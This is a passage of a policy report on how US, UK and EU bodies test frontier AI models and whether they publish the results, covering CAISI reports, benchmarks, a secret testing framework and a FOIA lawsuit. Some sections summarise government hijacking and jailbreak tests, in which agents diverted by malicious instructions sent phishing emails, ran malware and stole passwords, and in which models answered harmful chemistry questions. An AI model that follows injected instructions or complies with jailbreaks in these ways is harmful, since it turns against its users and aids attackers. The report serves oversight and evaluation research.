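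The FRONTIER Act in the House would license assessors instead of models and require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor. This would bring in more testers than the government could employ, but an assessor that depends on a few rich clients may be reluctant to upset them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would address this by reporting yearly on the assessors' independence.

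### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, did not sign.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

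All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and meet its commitment without anyone having tested a model.

Even a thorough audit under the accord would not be an official evaluation, because no government body runs or orders it. The dated commitments also don't include giving the findings to the government. If an auditor found a dangerous capability, officials might not learn of it unless the company chose to tell them.

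In Europe, the AI Office could appoint the same firm to do the same work as an independent expert under Article 92. The developer would then have to give the firm access or risk a fine, and the firm would report to the AI Office.

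## What US testers have published

Since September 2025, the American testing centre has published at least five reports on individual AI models or model families, all Chinese. American models appear in these reports only for comparison.

The centre's first two model reports, from late 2024, covered two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre and its British counterpart tested both models before release and published their methods and scores. According to NIST, the centre also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies under its agreements with them. Both models had closed weights, so closed weights alone don't rule out publication. The NIST website lists no later report from the centre devoted to an American model.

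The same list has an entry on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. The entry is probably a sixth report on a Chinese model, since its summary opens much like the earlier assessments.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Weights | Subjects tested | Methods and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (with UK AISI) | US | Closed | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Both |
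| December 2024 | o1 (with UK AISI) | US | Closed | Biology, hacking, software and AI development | Both |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Open | Hacking, software, science, maths, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Both |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | Hacking, software, science, maths, censorship, adoption | Scores; for methods, mostly a reference to the DeepSeek report |
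| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | Hacking, software, science, maths, abstract reasoning, cost | Scores; methods in outline |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Open | Hacking, software, science, maths, security, safeguards | Both |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | China | Not yet open; release due by 27 July | Hacking, safeguards | Both, for a small set of tests |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | Open | Not given in NIST's list | Not given in NIST's list |

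### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, concluded that DeepSeek's models trailed the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

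How far DeepSeek trailed in performance depended on the subject. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, solved 40%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 66.7% to 54.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American model was only about one point ahead. An American model led on nearly every benchmark, but it wasn't always the same one, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both maths tests. The scores also appear in the report on Kimi K2 Thinking that CAISI published that December.

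The security results were more lopsided. The centre built agents on each model and gave them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

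DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The announcement leaves out the underlying rates, so that ratio is hard to interpret. The Kimi K2 report does give rates, finding that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

On cost, the centre found that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average, across 13 benchmarks.

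Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond these findings when he said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests showed that three models from one company were easy to hijack and jailbreak, which is a good reason to be careful with those models. They couldn't show that the weakness came from being foreign, and the centre's later work suggests that it didn't. In July 2026, the centre tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, and none of them worked.

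### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026

The second DeepSeek report had a plainer title and no quotation from a politician. Its main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks. The table shows the scores of V4 Pro and the two stronger American models, and whether the centre had used each benchmark in its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation.

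| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | No |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | No |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | No |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% | Yes |
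| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 100% | 92% | 97% | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 95% | 96% | Yes |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 99% | 94% | 96% | Yes |

To turn such scores into a single figure, the centre borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

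p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

The centre fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The centre judged V4 Pro's performance similar to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

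The main published challenge to this result comes from DeepSeek's own figures, which show V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then only about two months old. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its technical report and had an obvious interest in choosing flattering ones. The centre answered that it had committed to its own benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results.

The choice of benchmarks produces most of the gap. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of about 4 points on the five older benchmarks and about 28 on the four newer ones. There is good reason to add new tests, since nearly every model now gets over 90% on the old maths ones, which can no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were also not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on them. But the centre cites no dated list of benchmarks that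 an outsider could check. It could provide one next time by publishing the list before it starts testing. Two months later, its GLM-5.2 tests left out ARC-AGI-2 and included a new hacking benchmark.

The result also depends on how the subjects are weighted. Each of the five counts equally, so the single set of abstract puzzles counts as much as the three maths tests together. Hacking, where V4 Pro did worst, also has only one benchmark, and the centre estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks. Eight months is probably a fair summary of these tests, but a different and equally reasonable weighting could change that figure.

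The centre used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores to guard against running the model badly. It gave every model the same agent software and limits on how much text it could process. It acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of those limits and its choice of prompts and software.

This time the cost finding favoured the Chinese model, V4 Pro. The centre compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures. Even so, this finding makes the report easier to trust than one in which every result favours American models.

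### Reports since June 2026

CAISI published another model assessment after the June 2026 order to stop publishing them. The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) is dated 8 July, but it went online on 17 July, according to CAISI's summary (2026). It was evidently edited after 8 July, because it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

The centre found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test scored only willingness and detail, so a detailed wrong answer would count against the model as much as a correct one.

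The safeguard comparison is slightly uneven because the centre tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without any such filters. A company hosting the model itself might use it this way, but the centre acknowledges that a customer of Z.ai's own service might get different answers.

The GLM-5.2 report is about a Chinese model, but it also contains an unusual amount about closed American models, including hacking scores for named models in its appendix. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. For these tests, the centre used versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off. The public can't use these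 versions, and the developers presumably supplied them.

Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot AI released the model and before anyone could download the weights. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network with good security staff would be harder to attack.

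Because they worked quickly, the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. They also gave GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark as 24%, although the earlier GLM-5.2 report gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment doesn't explain why the scores differ. A change in setup could easily account for it, but a reader comparing the two reports might think the model had changed.

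Neither July report covers Chinese propaganda or censorship, and Representative Ro Khanna complained about the omission in August. But the V4 Pro report had left the subject out in May, so the June order can't fully explain the omission. The most recent censorship scores in the five reports are for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### The figure of 40 evaluations

The Commerce Department added three companies to its testing agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, stated that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on models not yet released. Some accounts have since wrongly described these as 40 published evaluations.

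By that date, five model reports were public: the two from 2024 and the first three on Chinese models. If all five belong to the 40, fewer than one in eight was public. But the figure may cover only tests under agreements with developers, since the sentence that gives it follows a description of such testing. The centre needed no agreement to test open Chinese models, so only the two 2024 reports would count, and the public share would fall below 5%.

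The number of models involved is also unclear because NIST doesn't define what counts as an evaluation. If testing one model for hacking, biology and chemistry counts as three evaluations, 40 evaluations could mean about 13 models. Delaying reports on unreleased models is easy to defend, because publishing them would have revealed products that developers hadn't announced. Publishing nothing for years about models that millions of people already use is harder to defend.

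The announcement didn't stay up for long. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later redirected to the centre's website. Transformer noted that the department gave no explanation. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models that summer, so the amount of unpublished testing has probably grown.

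### Why only Chinese models get their own reports

The simplest explanation is that publication may depend on the developer's consent. A developer that lends the government an unreleased model can set conditions on publication, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. The 2024 reports fit this explanation, since both companies cooperated with the tests.

But consent doesn't fully explain which models get a report. OpenAI's gpt-oss is American and open, so the centre could have written a report on it without asking anyone. It used the model only as a comparison for DeepSeek and Kimi. By contrast, Kimi K3 got its own report while its weights were still private. The centre can also test closed American models much as any customer would once they are on sale, and it queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through commercial cloud services for the GLM-5.2 report. The developer's nationality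 is therefore a better predictor of which models get a report than whether their weights are open.

Contracts may explain part of the remaining difference. According to NIST's May release, the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards. These arrangements make the results more sensitive than those from testing a public model. The release doesn't list publication among the agreements' purposes, but they may still allow it.

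The best-documented reason is policy. According to the 2025 DeepSeek announcement, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The centre must also assess American systems, but the announcement mentions no similar instruction to publish the results. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a March 2026 presentation, lists tracking competition with China and encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad among the centre's focus areas, and a critical report on an American model would not serve either aim very well.

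Even politicians who want more publication tend to praise the reports on Chinese models. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the DeepSeek findings had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The same argument applies to American models, which American businesses use far more.

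As a result, a hospital can read a 21-page government report on GLM-5.2, but for GPT-5.5 it has to rely on a few comparison scores and whatever OpenAI chooses to quote in its system card.

### The red-teaming study that NIST never published

NIST was already withholding results before the present administration. In October 2024, a few dozen AI researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days attacking a language model and several other AI systems. Wired reported in August 2025 that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including leaking personal data and spreading misinformation. NIST completed a report on the exercise but never released it.

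Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

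If this account is accurate, officials guessed what their future superiors would dislike and acted on the guess, without needing an order from the new administration. They may have guessed badly, because the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of red-teaming. But the plan also directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its AI risk framework, so a report that dealt with misinformation might still have been unwelcome.

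### The NIST platform and the DualChem benchmark

In July 2026, another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched a public testing platform called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps private. NIST (2026) says its leaderboard will name each eligible model and give its scores with a measure of uncertainty. At launch, the leaderboard had three tests and results from one model.

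NIST posts AITE results online but treats the submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. Developers know these terms before they submit anything. This is a workable answer to the consent problem, although a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to submit a model.

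AITE's first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). AITE may eventually help buyers choose a product, but these tasks don't test for the abilities that worry security officials, such as whether a model can help someone attack a power station or make a nerve agent.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that appeared on 28 October 2026, comes closer. Scale AI built it under a research agreement with CAISSI, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Its 600 questions cover topics such as how to synthesise a compound, where the same method could produce something useful or harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually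 answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

A private company produced these results, so they are not an official evaluation of any of the 30 models. Scale is withholding the test data, which protects the benchmark but makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. Scale's researchers also wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model, but accuracy scores can't show that without a comparison group of novices who don't use one.

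## Who decides on publication in the United States

Before June 2026, CAISI published its model reports through NIST, its parent agency. Since then, officials in the White House and the security agencies appear to have taken over much of the decision about what to publish. Court filings and public letters document part of this shift. Other details come from unnamed officials, some of whom may have been defending their side in a dispute within the administration.

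### How CAISI published before June 2026

CAISI's early reports appeared on NIST's website alongside the institute's other research. NIST staff normally review technical papers before publication, mainly to check that the work is sound.

CAISI was never fully independent, though. No statute gives it a right to publish, so the commerce secretary could always have stopped a report. Politicians had also influenced what CAISI published, through the AI Action Plan's instruction on Chinese models and Lutnick's comments on the first DeepSeek report.

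But CAISI published findings that didn't suit the administration, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost advantage. This suggests that the testers still controlled the technical content.

### The instruction to stop public reports

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

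The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold a working attack method but a weaker reason to withhold benchmark scores, especially those for Chinese models that anyone could download. Benchmark scores made up most of CAISI's recent reports.

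In the reply that Gizmodo quotes, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

No written version of the instruction is public, so its exact scope is uncertain. It evidently wasn't a complete ban, because CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The pause probably hadn't expired by then, since the framework wasn't due until August. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved each report separately. The nine-day delay before the GLM-5.2 report went online could be due to a wait for approval or to ordinary editing.

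CAISI had not published a report on an American model since December 2024, so the halt changed less in practice than the headlines suggested. The bigger change was that officials outside the Commerce Department could apparently now block a report's publication.

### The cyber office and the Commerce Department

The halt followed a contest over who would test AI models. While the Commerce Department was adding to its testing agreements in May, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Cairncross, was developing its own framework. The framework would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

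ONCD was a surprising winner. The legal scholar Frazier (2026) explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that Congress created the office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy but gave it few powers of its own. It has about 85 employees, and its director's influence depends largely on the president's confidence. Cairncross told the Senate at his confirmation that he lacked a technical background in the subject.

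Cairncross wasn't the main advocate of the executive order either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly pushed for it because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. President Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft a few hours before the ceremony, without warning either man. According to Frazier, Trump reportedly did so at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks argued in part that AI companies were already working with the government, including by letting CAISI test their models.

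CAISI's work had therefore been a reason not to sign the order. The version Trump signed on 2 June left Commerce with only an advisory role. The Journal called it a win for Bessent and Cairncross. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

CAISI formally answered to the commerce secretary, so it isn't obvious how Cairncross could tell it to stop publishing. According to Bueno Rebolledo, a senior Commerce official told The Information in October that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If that is true, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI in June with Lutnick's agreement, which may explain how he could give the instruction.

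A White House official gave The Information a less friendly account, saying that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the White House. Both accounts are anonymous, and each makes the speaker's employer look good. Both could be true, because Lutnick could have invited the two men in and then found it hard to work with them.

### Who may share assessments under Executive Order 14409

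Senator Ted Budd noted in his June letter, released by his office, that the executive order lets the NSA director decide when it is appropriate to share assessments with AI developers and researchers. On that reading, the order provides no way for the results to reach the public.

The order's main aim was to inform the government. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described it as making officials more aware of security risks by giving them an "early look" at powerful models.

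The "trusted partners" who get a model early don't necessarily get the NSA's assessment of it either. A bank could spend weeks using an unreleased model to look for flaws in its own systems without learning how well the model did in the agency's tests.

The rule covers assessments from the classified benchmarking process. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the order doesn't obviously stop it from publishing its own results. The June halt therefore looks like a separate policy choice. Officials may have worried that an unclassified score would reveal a classified one. For example, if CAISI reported that a model had solved nearly every task in a public hacking benchmark, readers could guess that it had also passed the NSA's threshold.

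### Senator Budd's letter and the director's resignation

Budd's letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios asked the administration to keep letting CAISI publish. Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, received only a copy, as did Bessent, the NSA director and several others. Budd evidently thought the White House now decided whether CAISI could publish.

Budd accepted much of the security argument. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign adversaries could steal American technology or corrupt the data used to train models. But he thought the NSA and CAISI could work together, and that published findings helped companies and outside researchers build better tests. His request that CAISI publish "to the extent possible" left officials broad discretion to withhold sensitive details.

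The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks after the letter, but no public evidence connects the two. Budd's only examples of useful reports were the two on DeepSeek, so more reports on Chinese models might have satisfied him.

The Commerce Department then confirmed in July that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was stepping down after three months, but gave no reason (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Axios' sources said that he had resigned. Fall had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

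Fall's resignation left CAISI without a full-time leader who could argue for releasing its work. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director while continuing to run NIST. No public evidence connects the resignation to the publication halt.

### The unpublished testing framework

The argument over secrecy then spread from test results to the rules for testing. On 3 August, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 "was complete by the deadline". The White House wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

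The order classifies only the benchmarking process. The Next Web reported that the official, when asked about the framework, said that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". This remark doesn't explain why the government would withhold unclassified material. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* gives a fuller version of the government's position, which is that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that the security tests could contain classified information. This justifies hiding the tests, but it doesn't explain why the procedure around them has to be secret too.

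The White House was still within the terms of the order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* points out that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. According to people who spoke to Semafor, officials said they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

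Allied governments were apparently uncertain too. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. In mid-October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

### Objections from companies, the left and the right

The industry's main worry, Semafor reported, was that companies that had not been at the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

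Critics on the right feared hidden regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Sam Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, filed his own request for the framework. He told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records".

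Critics who want stricter oversight objected too. According to Fortune (2026), ARI called the framework a rulebook for keeping technology companies from endangering the public, and argued that it couldn't work if only those companies knew its contents. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan told the Daily Signal that the decision was disappointing. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

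On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations asked President Trump to release the framework. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort, according to Semafor. In the letter, posted on ARI's website, the signatories thanked the administration for its work on safe and innovative AI and then asked it to develop the framework openly.

These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, but they can agree on this point because Thierer needs to see the rules to show that the programme is too burdensome, and ARI needs to see them to show that it is too weak. Officials could black out the benchmarks and the threshold so that publication doesn't help developers evade the tests.

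### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls.

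Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for similar records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the government set up under the same executive order. The group was partly concerned about corruption. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that the president took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes, and wanted to know whether donations could affect how the government treated AI companies.

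The group did not ask for test results, and it later told the court that it wasn't seeking the classified benchmarks either. Even if it won on every point, the public would learn how the review works but not what the testers found.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to handle the request quickly. The law gives them ten days to decide whether to do so, and only ONCD gave a substantive reply in that time. It said it would need more than 20 days because of its limited resources. OSTP asked the group to send the request another way.

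On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington, asking it to order them to produce the records by the end of the month. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that Congress can't oversee programmes whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, several more models would have passed through a review that outsiders couldn't examine.

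Protect Democracy also argued that Congress should know how the clearinghouse worked before voting on whether to extend a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September, and an administration official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

Protect Democracy sued quite early. According to its own *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), ONCD, the Treasury and the export control bureau had until 4 September to give a substantive answer, and OSTP had longer. The group's complaint about the missed ten-day deadline was stronger than its complaint that it had received no records.

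### The 132 pages and the September agreement

OSTP released the first records, totaling 132 pages, about two weeks after the suit. Protect Democracy shared them with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything. He learned little beyond the unsurprising fact that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

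In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the two sides narrowed the request to four items: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that she expected to agree on a schedule for producing the records very soon.

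The parties reached an agreement that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement. The refusal may not have breached it, since agreements of this kind usually settle when an agency will answer and leave it free to claim exemptions.

### The refusal of 30 October

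On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four agencies. They had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and were withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government also supplied an index that describes each record without revealing its contents, which is standard in FOIA cases.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
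|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers only information properly classified to protect national security. ONCD wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage". But a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified, and officials had discussed it with company staff, many of whom probably had no security clearance.

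The two positions can be reconciled. Officials may have classified the document after August, which US rules have allowed in some circumstances even after someone requests a record. Or a few passages may be classified, in which case the agency would normally black them out and release the rest. But the government said it couldn't reasonably separate any part for release, which is hard to accept for a document that reportedly covers such matters as secure storage and access logs.

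Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cited the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which isn't an obvious fit for a framework it wrote itself. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. ONCD claimed it for the messages because the lists of trusted partners came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well because a draft is part of internal deliberation. The framework looks more like a final decision, and showing it to outside companies makes it harder to call internal. Hammond argued in August that ONCD and the agencies have no executive privilege, but the protection for presidential communications can sometimes cover final documents, so the government may have a stronger case than he suggested.

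The draft order is also the only record the government listed on the question of legal authority, which suggests that the search found no separate memorandum explaining which law allows the government to run the programmes. This doesn't prove that the programmes lack a legal basis, because officials may be relying on the published order.

The government blacked out 132 pages, but according to its index, officials were writing to AI companies from 25 June to identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. That was the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the date on the framework. The evidence that the government had a role in deciding who could use unreleased models therefore no longer comes only from press reports and the companies' accounts.

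Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. If the dispute continues, the judge can read the seven-page framework in private to check whether the exemptions apply.

### CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House

While the case continued, CAISSI was moving closer to the White House. The Information wrote on 12 October that the three senior officials due to move there would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. That month, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's AI policy, as Bueno Rebolledo noted. The Commerce Department had once hoped to lead in this field.

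On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who knew about the discussions. They asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

The two reports may describe the same change. The Information quoted a White House official and the Associated Press spoke to former officials, so they probably had different sources. The White House had therefore fairly likely gained more control over the centre, but it is less certain how the arrangement works day to day. Formally, CAISI still belonged to the Commerce Department, and Raman was still its acting director.

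The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, since CAISI published reports on Chinese models in July, but it fairly describes how little the public learns about American models.

Some critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Its budget is small. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, even lower than Transformer's estimate. Both groups could be right, since a better-funded centre could run more tests and still publish fewer results.

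The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISSI. Instead, it issued a statement that cited the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership". It did not say who now approves CAISSI reports. A formal transfer would probably have produced a written order naming the responsible official, but under an informal arrangement the White House can hold back a report without leaving any record that could be obtained through a FOIA request.

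## What the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments publish, and who decides there

UK AISI also moved closer to the head of its government in 2026, but it kept publishing reports about named American models. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to test models, yet no test results from its AI Office were public by early December. Other governments mostly publish guides to testing or lists of approved products.

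### The British policy on publication

According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems.

In February 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set out a narrower publication policy (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It couldn't test every model released, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as training compute and how accessible the model would be.

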